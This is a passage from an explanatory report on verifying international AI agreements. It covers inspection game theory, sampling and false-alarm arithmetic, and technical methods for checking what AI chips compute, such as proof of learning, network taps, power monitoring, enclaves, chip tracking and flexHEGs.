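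In this equilibrium, the fines exactly pay for the checks. But in 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that the inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors and escaped, so the checks were not really random.

A transport company can tolerate 2.5 percent of its passengers dodging the fare, but the parties to an AI agreement might not be able to tolerate a single violation. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, let the inspector announce the probability of an inspection in advance. The other player can't openly threaten to cheat because it has already promised to comply. If the Munich company credibly announced that it would check 6 percent of passengers, every passenger would do better to buy a ticket.

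The announcement has to be credible because, if it deterred cheating, the company would be paying for checks that caught nobody and would be tempted to cut them. The inspector is in the same position as the government in the flood-plain problem. A treaty could reduce the temptation by fixing a minimum number of visits and funding the inspectors for years ahead.

A fixed number of visits creates another difficulty if the inspected side can count them. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied how to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods or events. Suppose a treaty allows one visit in two months, and inspectors can detect a violation only in the month it happens. A cheat gains 1 if they miss the violation and loses 1 if they catch it. If the visit always comes in the first month, the cheat waits for the second. The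 inspector does best to visit in the first month with probability one third and otherwise save the visit for the second. The cheat can then expect to gain one third, whether it cheats at once or waits and cheats only if the visit has been used.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general formula for such games. With the same payoffs and three visits in twelve months, a cheat can expect to gain 0.55. With six visits it can expect 0.18, and the gain disappears only when the inspector can visit every month. If the inspector commits to the schedule in advance, the other side complies for as long as any visits remain, but it is free to cheat after the last one. Inspectors can avoid this by keeping a visit in reserve or by using checks that the other side cannot see.

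One of Dresher's examples was a ban on nuclear tests, where inspectors would have to choose which suspicious tremors to investigate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026). Suppose that 100 tremors a year could have been either earthquakes or tests, and that inspectors chose among them at random. Seven visits would have had a 7 percent chance of finding a single secret test, which would have deterred a state only if its loss from being caught was more than 13 times its gain from the test. With three visits, the loss would have had to be more than 32 times the gain. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Daley stresses that both proposed inspection quotas were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks on a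 complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

### Sampling

Inspectors who can't examine everything can examine a random sample. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes this for the production of flexHEGs, tamper-proof units that would sit on AI chips and prove how owners use the chips or block forbidden uses. Because a government might try to slip compromised units into the supply, inspectors would take perhaps one finished device in a thousand, test it thoroughly and compare detailed images of the chip with the approved design.

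If inspectors sample each device independently with probability *p*, they miss any given bad device with probability 1 − *p* and miss all *n* bad devices with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The sample therefore contains at least one bad device with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 bad devices and a sampling rate of one in a thousand, this is about 63 percent. The sample contains one bad device on average, but it sometimes contains several and often none.

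| Bad devices | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A company that would gain three times as much from cheating as it would lose if caught will be deterred only if it faces at least a 75 percent chance of detection. At this sampling rate, the chance would be that high only if the company's plan required at least about 1,400 bad devices. Sampling could therefore deter a plan to train a large model in secret, which would take many chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that other violations need far fewer devices. A few compromised devices might be enough to run a model in forbidden ways, and a single one, which the sample would almost certainly miss, might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

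These figures also depend on the examiners recognising every bad device they open. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 falls from 63 to 39 percent. Sampling a factory's output also can't reveal chips that somebody has already hidden elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors will have more trouble finding those chips as the hidden sites get smaller.

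### Detection in time

A cheater may not care about getting caught once it has what it wanted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, therefore aims to deter diversion "through the risk of early detection". It starts from the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It then estimates how long a state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming the state has already built the necessary plants and tested everything else.

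The IAEA puts this conversion time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors need to check materials with shorter conversion times more often.

An AI agreement would need a similar estimate of how long a cheater would take to gain a decisive lead. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives one from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who have proposed a joint regime for the United States and China. They think the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If so, inspectors would have years to find it. But the estimate depends on how much computing power dangerous AI requires, and researchers keep finding ways to train models with less. *Introducing Plan A*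 warns that agreements between countries that don't trust each other will become impossible once a university's computers are powerful enough to build dangerous AI.

A cheat that uses its declared data centres can move much faster. Ten thousand of the chips described in the opening section would take about a hundred days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors visit on days 30, 60 and 90, and each visit has a 50 percent chance of revealing a forbidden run, they have an 87.5 percent chance of discovering it before it ends. But if the other side needs 30 days to respond, the third visit comes too late, and the chance of detecting the run in time falls to 75 percent. With forty thousand chips, the cheat could finish in 25 days, before the first visit. Daley writes that detecting a run after developers have trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

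Good timing can make a few inspections more effective. Avenhaus considers a facility that has one light inspection during each year and a thorough one at the end, which is certain to reveal any cheating. The cheater's gain grows steadily until an inspection detects the cheating. If the light inspection is also reliable, it should come at mid-year, so that no cheating can last more than six months. To deter cheating, the penalty must then exceed half the gain from a full year of it.

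If the lighter inspection misses half of all violations, it should come after four months, and the penalty must be more than two thirds of the full-year gain. But if the inspection is reliable and the facility's operators cannot tell when it happens, as with a remote meter reading, the inspector can choose the date at random. A penalty of just over 37 percent of the full-year gain is then enough.

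### False alarms

More sensitive monitoring also produces more false accusations. Suppose developers declare 2,000 training runs a year, four of which break the rules. A monitoring system that flags 95 percent of violations and mistakenly flags 1 percent of lawful runs will flag about 3.8 violations and 20 lawful runs a year, so only 16 percent of its alarms are real. If the agreement deterred more cheating and only one run a year broke the rules, less than 5 percent of alarms would be real, so each alarm would be weaker evidence of a violation.

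A second test with the same error rates would help a great deal, because about 95 percent of the runs that failed both would be real violations. That figure holds only if the two tests err independently. An unusual but lawful kind of training that produces a false result on one test may also produce one on the other.

False alarms weaken deterrence because a party that complies may be punished anyway. If the probability of that is α, the chance of catching a real cheat must exceed (*G* + α*L*)/(*G* + *L*) to deter cheating. With a gain *G* of $3 billion, a loss *L* of $9 billion and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the threshold rises from 25 to 32.5 percent. If inspectors can adjust their test, Avenhaus advises them to announce the lowest false-alarm rate at which complying is still the better choice.

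The right punishment also depends on how reliable the evidence is. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analysed a cartel whose members agree to hold back production to keep prices high. They can see the market price but not each other's output, so a fall in the price may mean that somebody has cheated or that customers are buying less. The cartel can survive if its members respond to a low price by competing freely for a limited period and then holding back production again.

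Suppose two AI developers play the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section every month and care about future months as much as the present one. Each gets 3 a month when both hold back and 1 when both race. A developer that cheats by racing while the other holds back gets 4. The chance of an alarm each month is 5 percent when both hold back, which would be a false alarm, and 50 percent when one cheats. After every alarm, both race for a fixed number of months.

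| Racing after each alarm | Long-run monthly payoff if both comply | Does it deter cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.90 | No |
| 2 months | 2.82 | Yes |
| 12 months | 2.25 | Yes |
| Forever | 1 | Yes |

A cheat gains 1 but makes an alarm 45 percentage points more likely. If an alarm triggers two months of racing, the cheat loses about 3.6 compared with carrying on under the agreement, so cheating loses it 1.6 on average, more than it gains. One month of racing is too short to deter cheating. Permanent racing would deter it, but a false alarm would probably destroy the agreement within a few years, so the best punishment is the shortest one that deters cheating.

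If the punishment deters everyone, every alarm is false, and both developers know it. They still have to race for two months after an alarm, because cheating would become worthwhile if they ignored alarms. Governments might find it hard to punish a rival they believe is innocent. The method also works only if both sides can return to restraint afterwards. A two-month price war does no lasting harm to a cartel, but two months of unrestricted AI development might give one side a lead the other could never close.

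### When an agreement is stable

Aarne and Petrie analyse a case where a breach starts a race that nobody can undo. Two powers have an AI agreement, and each values keeping it at 1. If one secretly defects, the other eventually finds out and defects too, and they race. With probability *c* the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a war or the loss of control over AI. Otherwise one of them wins. Winning is worth *V*, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If there is no catastrophe, the side that defected first wins with probability *r*, so defecting is worth *V*(1 − *c*)*r*. The agreement is stable when this is less than 1, so *r* must be less than 1/(*V*(1 − *c*)).

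Inspection matters here because it affects *r*. If the other side discovers a breach immediately, the race starts almost level and *r* is close to one half. The longer the breach stays secret, the higher *r* becomes.

Aarne and Petrie suggest values of 1.5 for *V* and 10 percent for *c*. They base *c* on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. An uncontrolled race would presumably raise that chance. With these values, the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 0.74. If *V* is 2, the limit falls to 0.56.

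| Value of winning | Limit on *r* if catastrophe risk is 5% | If 10% | If 30% | Risk above which defecting never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 67% |

The last column sets *r* to 1. Even a party that is certain to win by defecting does better to keep the agreement if *V*(1 − *c*) is less than 1, or *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*V*. Aarne and Petrie print this condition as *c* greater than 1/*V*, which does not follow from their inequality and agrees with it only when *V* is 2. The difference matters most for large prizes. If *V* were 4 and *c* were 30 percent, the agreement would be stable under the printed condition, however likely the defector was to win. But under the inequality, defecting would be the better choice if the chance of winning was above 36 percent.

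Suppose that each month of undetected cheating raises *r* by 0.05, starting from one half. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, inspectors have nearly five months to discover a breach when the prize *V* is worth 1.5, and about one month when it is worth 2. When it is worth 3, the limit on *r* is below the starting value of one half, so even immediate detection would not make the agreement stable. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state which valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put *V* anywhere from 2 to 10. They think 1.5 is more reasonable because states also care about keeping what they have, but the case for stability depends heavily on that judgment.

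It also depends on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since states would presumably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.61 when winning is worth 1.5, and from 0.56 to 0.41 when winning is worth 2. In the second case, again, no inspection would be fast enough. A defector with a big lead might also slow down to work on safety, which would lower its risk of catastrophe and make defecting more attractive.

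Even a stable agreement may need a good deal of trust, because this game is a stag hunt. With the original values and *r* at 0.7, complying is worth 1 and defecting 0.945 if the other side complies. If the other side defects, complying is worth 0.405 and defecting 0.675, assuming the race is even when both defect. A side therefore does better by complying only if it is at least 83 percent sure that the other will comply. Inspections that merely keep the agreement stable may not provide that much confidence.

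The basic model treats the two sides as equally strong, but Aarne and Petrie argue that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might gain by joining an agreement. With *V* at 1.5 and *c* at 10 percent, such a leader could expect 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. It would accept if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. Aarne and Petrie add that the weaker side could offer concessions to win the leader over. It could give up a lot and still do better than the 0.27 it could expect from a race. But if each side thought it had an 80 percent chance of winning, both would refuse, just as two overconfident players in Fearon's $100 game would fight rather than divide the money.

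## Checking what AI chips compute and whether any are hidden

The calculations above took the chance of detection as given, but it depends on what inspectors can find out about a computer. An inspector can count the AI chips in a rack but cannot tell by looking whether they are training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Reading the chips' memory would reveal this, but it would also give the inspector the model weights, training methods and customers' data, which the owner most wants to protect.

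### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They need to check that a state dismantling warheads under a treaty has not handed over dummies, but no state will let a rival study a real warhead. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

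The inspectors first choose a reference warhead, for instance from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. They then compare other warheads with it. A machine fires neutrons through each object, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each point. Those counts would reveal the design, so the host loads each detector beforehand with a secret number of counts. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point, the host loads that detector with 700, and loads the others so that they also reach a total of 1,000. A real warhead then produces about 1,000 everywhere, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design. A dummy that let 450 neutrons through at the same point would produce 1,150.

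The host could try to cheat by loading 550 for the dummy, so it must prepare one set of detectors for the reference and one for the other object before the inspectors decide which set goes with which. If the sets differ, the inspectors have an even chance of exposing the fraud in each round, and a cheat would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection through five rounds.

In 2016, Philippe and colleagues tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes and could tell when two arrangements differed. Their detectors contained no electronics, which removed one way for either side to tamper with the test. Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

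Two features of the warhead test carry over to AI. The host commits itself before the inspectors choose what to check, and the inspectors receive a yes or no instead of the data. But inspectors can compare a warhead with a nearly identical one of the same type, whereas every training run is new, so they have to repeat some of the training computation to check it.

### One training run from start to finish

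Suppose company A declares that it will use ten thousand chips for about a hundred days to train a model, and an agency from a rival country has to confirm that A did what it declared and nothing else. A is the prover and the agency is the verifier. Nobody has carried out such a check at full scale, but researchers have proposed methods for each step.

Before the run starts, A commits to its code, its training data and the random numbers that will determine the order of the data. It does this with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. A sends the agency the hashes and keeps the files. If the agency later asks to check a file, A can't substitute another one, because its hash wouldn't match the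 one A sent.

During the run, A regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's current weights, and sends the agency its hash. Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of record in 2021 and called it "proof of learning". Suppose the checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 intervals. The agency picks ten at random and has the declared code rerun on the declared data, to check whether the checkpoint at the start of each interval produces the one at the end. This repeats only 1 percent of the computation. If A had falsified 30 percent of the intervals, the agency would have a 97 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If A had falsified only 1 percent, perhaps to train on a little forbidden data, the chance would be just under 10 percent.

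In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed using such records to check compliance with international agreements. Each chip would occasionally store a hash of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to match each hash to a declared run. If a hidden run used 1 percent of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those chips.

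Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for ways to check the data with less computation. A model briefly does better on examples it has just seen, so the agency can test a checkpoint to see whether A trained it on the data declared for that interval. Their methods detected every published technique for forging a proof of learning, but newer techniques may evade them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to defeat a partial rerun.

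Even if no one cheats, a rerun may not match the original result exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total, and AI chips do not always add in the same order. The agency can accept small differences, which leaves some room for cheating, or require software that keeps the order the same, which may slow the chips down. A faulty chip can also cause a mismatch, so the two sides would need to agree on how to investigate mismatches.

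### Recording the traffic

So far, most of the evidence comes from A. To get records that A can't edit, the agency could install network taps, which copy whatever passes along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The tap sends the agency only hashes of the traffic, while A keeps the traffic itself. When the agency challenges a hash, A has to produce the matching data and show that its declared work accounts for that data. If A had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 at random would give the agency a 96 percent chance of finding a false one, however much traffic there was.

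The two sides do not have to trust the same processor. A simple glass splitter gives A an exact copy of everything the tap sends to the agency, so A can compute the hashes itself and confirm that no secrets are leaving with them. The device also removes places in the traffic where A could hide a message, using random numbers that the two sides generate jointly so that neither can choose them. The designers have not yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

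This arrangement works better for a data centre that serves customers than for one that trains models. When a finished model answers questions, the questions and answers pass through the tap. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building, so A could train a secret model without the tap recording the work, although it would have trouble getting the model or its answers out. Taps on the internal cables would capture more, but those cables carry so much data that the taps could probably record only a sample.

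A rerun needs A's real weights and data, so A must trust that they won't leak from the site, and the agency must trust that the result won't be faked there. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and secure together. Cankaya would instead put three small, isolated clusters in A's building: one that A trusts, one that the agency trusts and one from a third party. All three process the same material, and no result leaves the room until their results match.

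Ordinary AI chips that nobody trusts can do the heavy calculation, because the agency's machine does not send them the answer A has claimed, so a compromised chip can't simply return it. The agency's machine could still leak a little information through deliberate disagreements, each of which could convey one bit. Cankaya therefore proposes an agreed limit on disagreements, beyond which they would count as suspicious.

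### Looking for undeclared work

Even a perfect record of the declared run does not rule out a second run on the same chips. To check for one, the agency can make A fill the machines' memory with numbers generated from a key that the agency supplies. The agency then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and sets a deadline too short for A to recalculate the numbers or fetch them from another machine. Correct answers within the deadline show that A stored the numbers, which leaves almost no memory for a hidden model.

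The hardware engineering firm Amodo tested this on a server with Nvidia's H200 chips and reports the results in *Memory Wipes*. The numbers have to be slow to recalculate, so the machine computes long sequences in which each number depends on earlier ones, and keeps only those that are hard enough to reproduce. At first, the engineers had to compute about 2,000 numbers for every one they stored, and filling 130 gigabytes would have taken 61 hours. They then divided the memory into chunks, and now estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

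That estimate doesn't include the time to fill the disks. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged only about 160 megabytes per second and took more than an hour and a half to fill. Filling a GB200 system's 15 terabytes of storage could take over a day, and A couldn't use the machines during that time.

Measuring a chip's power use doesn't interrupt its work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the cable powering one H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of readings, their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

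The researchers then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the hardest one only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 percent, but they had designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may do less well against a new one.

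Another approach is to record only the permitted work and raise an alarm at anything that looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this, also on an H200. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the baseline recording was corrupt, the monitor could miss hidden training with no sign that it was failing. The test also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and a cluster of thousands of chips may behave differently from a single chip.

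Measuring the amount of work is harder than recognising its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could rule out if the operator did its best to conceal it. The energy a chip uses per operation varies so much that the same reading is compatible with very different amounts of work. On Nvidia's A100 chips, in the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the chip performs some kinds of operation faster than the declared kind. A deceptive schedule hid at least 41 percent.

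The figure fell to about 6 percent when the verifier had much stronger powers, such as rerunning the declared work under conditions it had observed. A cluster that could perform 10²⁶ operations during the agreed period could then still run about 6 × 10²⁴ hidden ones. A power meter is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for proving that A stayed below a limit.

### Chips that vouch for themselves

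Much of this equipment would be unnecessary if chips could produce trustworthy records of what they compute. An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from a device about its identity, software or activity. The manufacturer builds into the chip a secret key that the owner is not supposed to be able to read. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot lets it load only approved system software. That software can hash the program it is about to run and sign the hash with the key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.

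A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A and the agency could both examine a test program before sending it their encrypted data. The enclave would return a signed result without revealing either side's data to the other. Companies including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this technology. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

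Enclaves mainly protect customers who rent computers, and manufacturers often make no promises about attackers who can open the machine. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke commercial enclaves from leading manufacturers. A state that wanted to cheat would own the building and could work on its own chips for years. If it obtained a key, it could sign false statements that the verifier could not distinguish from true ones. Attestation alone is therefore weak evidence between rival states. The verifier would also need guards, cameras or surprise inspections to make sure nobody had tampered with the chips.

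Rivals may not trust the manufacturer either. China would have reason to doubt a signature from an American chip, and the United States one from a Huawei chip. Inspecting the chip may not resolve this, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without changing its layout, and even an electron microscope would probably miss the sabotage.

### What each method needs

Several reports try to combine these methods into a complete system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) catalogues dozens of methods. Baker and colleagues organise theirs into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own once fully developed. Harack and colleagues propose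 two routes, one using the enclaves in existing chips and the other using new network hardware. Both would send evidence to the neutral data centre.

| Method | What the parties must trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The chip's maker, design and secret key | May require replacing insecure chips | Already in some chips, but probably hackable |
| **Network taps and reruns** | The cabling, physical guards and a secure place for reruns | Unknown; Cankaya's target is under 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1 percent | Designs and early pilots |
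| **Power sensors and reruns** | The sensors, the baseline and a secure place for reruns | Sensors and a separate cluster | Tests on single chips |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | The willingness of staff to talk | Needs no new technology | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear |
| **National intelligence** | Each state's own agencies | Builds on existing agencies | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

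The main disagreement is over whether to rely on the chips' own security. Harack and colleagues see existing enclaves as a possible quick start, although they want more research on how well these resist sophisticated attacks. Cankaya advises researchers to give up on making complex chips that two rival states would both trust, and to rely instead on machines that check each other. The attacks on enclaves support Cankaya's caution, but machines that check each other need a lot of guarded equipment, and nobody knows what that would cost across an entire industry.

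Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They think developers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats could probably get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress.

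Six layers help less if they share weaknesses. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and they worked independently, a cheat would escape all six less than 2 percent of the time. But network taps and power sensors both rely on a secure place for reruns, so a flaw there would weaken both. Interviews and whistleblower programmes would both fail if the staff were loyal to the project.

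How much evidence is needed also depends on what the agreement forbids. Cankaya argues that checking the total computation spent on training would be too crude to rule out secret development, and wants records detailed enough to identify each piece of work a model does. Such records would also let inspectors enforce bans on particular uses, such as helping to build weapons. An agreement that only limited large training runs could be verified with less evidence, which would put fewer of the owner's secrets at risk.

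### The first pilots

In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two attempts to build such tools. Amodo is making a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan, and its terms provide for publishing both positive and negative findings.

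Neither project appears to have published results for a complete system, and no findings from Lucid's red team seem to be public. Amodo has published its memory tests and a correction to its first estimates of wiping time, which had left out part of the security requirement. The two studies of power use on an H200 also used a machine that Amodo hosts. These and the A100 tests, whose results were discouraging, are the most useful public tests so far, but they cover only single chips and small systems.

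Lucid also lets other researchers use a site in Sunnyvale, California, for free if they agree to publish what they find. Lucid Labs' *Lab Access Program* describes a single cabinet with room to expand. The cabinet is suitable for testing power and network monitoring, but not for measuring a training run across a whole cluster.

### Following the chips

These methods can only check chips the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem of controlling AI chips into three parts: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere. They consider the monitored sites manageable because inspectors could cut the power as a last resort.

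New chips are also manageable because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Governments could register each chip at the factory and track it until it is installed in a monitored data centre. They could halt production at any factory whose output they could not track.

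A register is useful only if the chips stay where it lists them. Brass and Aarne proposed in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) that a chip could help prove its location by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal can travel faster than light, so a signed reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds of the server's message shows that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. This again depends on the chip's key staying secret. A chip that stops answering may have been moved or may just be broken, so inspectors would have to go and look.

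Many customers rent chips over the internet, so a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests auditing how much computation cloud companies sell to restricted customers. The provider multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed the customer used, and the time. For example, a customer that ran a thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 percent for 30 days would have used about 10²⁴ operations. Providers would need to share their figures, since one customer can rent from several of them.

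### Finding the chips that are already out there

Existing chips are the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has identified the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a comprehensive search by governments would find more. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but that does not always show which building the chips are in. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could also trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

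*Introducing Plan A* forecasts that the United States and China would locate 98.5 percent of these chips, which would still leave about 300,000 unaccounted for. To reach 98.5 percent, the two countries would have to rely heavily on honest declarations and intelligence work, because public records cover a much smaller share.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, roughly what 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips need. Sites of that size have large, distinctive cooling equipment, while smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings. In the analysis behind this limit, image-recognition software found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all of the few below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The limit also applies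 only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A cheater needs fewer chips to break an agreement with a lower compute threshold. The table assumes a run of about four months on chips that each use about a kilowatt and sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is more than an H100 usually achieves.

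| Compute threshold | Chips needed to reach it | Power | Would satellites find the site if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably, but near the limit |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1 MW | Not reliably |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.1 MW | No |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements with fixed limits on training runs. Two would ban runs above 10²⁷ operations, one above 10²⁵ and one above 10²⁴. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so inspectors could plausibly visit all of them. But it has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much electricity.

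Smaller projects are also less likely to have an informer. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a secret site, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent, compared with 18 percent for a site with 20 employees.

As training becomes more efficient, an agreement meant to prevent a particular capability would have to lower its threshold, and detection would fail first. Inspectors at a monitored site check the same chips whatever the threshold, and governments can keep tracking new chips at least until small secret factories can make useful ones. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't hold back any given capability forever. They would use it to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before those abilities spread.

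If governments tracked every new chip, the stock of hidden chips could not grow after the agreement began, and it would shrink as chips broke down. But the danger from hidden chips would decline only if they wore out faster than their owners learned to do more with them.

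## Chips that enforce an agreement themselves

Inspection makes cheating risky, but someone still has to notice a breach and decide how to respond. A chip that blocked forbidden work would remove the option to cheat, much as B in the opening game could have destroyed its own ability to race. The most ambitious such design is the flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, explain how it would work and warn that a highly secure version could take several years to develop.

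### The parts of a flexHEG

A sealed casing holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. If sensors detect an attempt to open the casing, a circuit wipes the device's secrets, including the private key it uses to sign statements. The circuit could also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip, permanently disabling it. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

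Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read the traffic, encrypt it for a particular recipient and sign statements about the work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests placing this processor next to fragile parts to make tampering harder for an attacker who gets through the casing.

The guarantee processor runs low-level software called firmware, which contains the ruleset. It accepts a new version only with the required signatures, which it checks against public keys installed during assembly. Each version expires after, say, three months. The processor then blocks the AI chip until the owner installs the next version, so an owner can't keep the old rules by ignoring updates. The parties can also leave out enforcement, in which case the device only produces attestations.

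### What happens to a forbidden job

Suppose the ruleset bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations unless the model has passed a safety test. A company starts a larger run on ten thousand chips without testing the model.

Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs and attaches a signed receipt to every intermediate result. When a chip builds on results from other chips, its processor adds their receipts to its own count without counting any operation twice. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total reaches the limit after about 116 days. The processors then check for a signed test result, find none and block any operation that would raise the total. No inspector is needed. The company still has a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations, which the rules allow.

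The company might try to get around the limit by training two models with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each and merging them. The receipts would add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the processors would block the merger. It might instead copy the unfinished model to ordinary chips and continue training there. To prevent this, the ruleset can let model weights leave a device only if they are encrypted for other approved devices. The company could also disguise the product of earlier computation as training data. Petrie and colleagues think this problem is probably solvable but have not settled on a solution.

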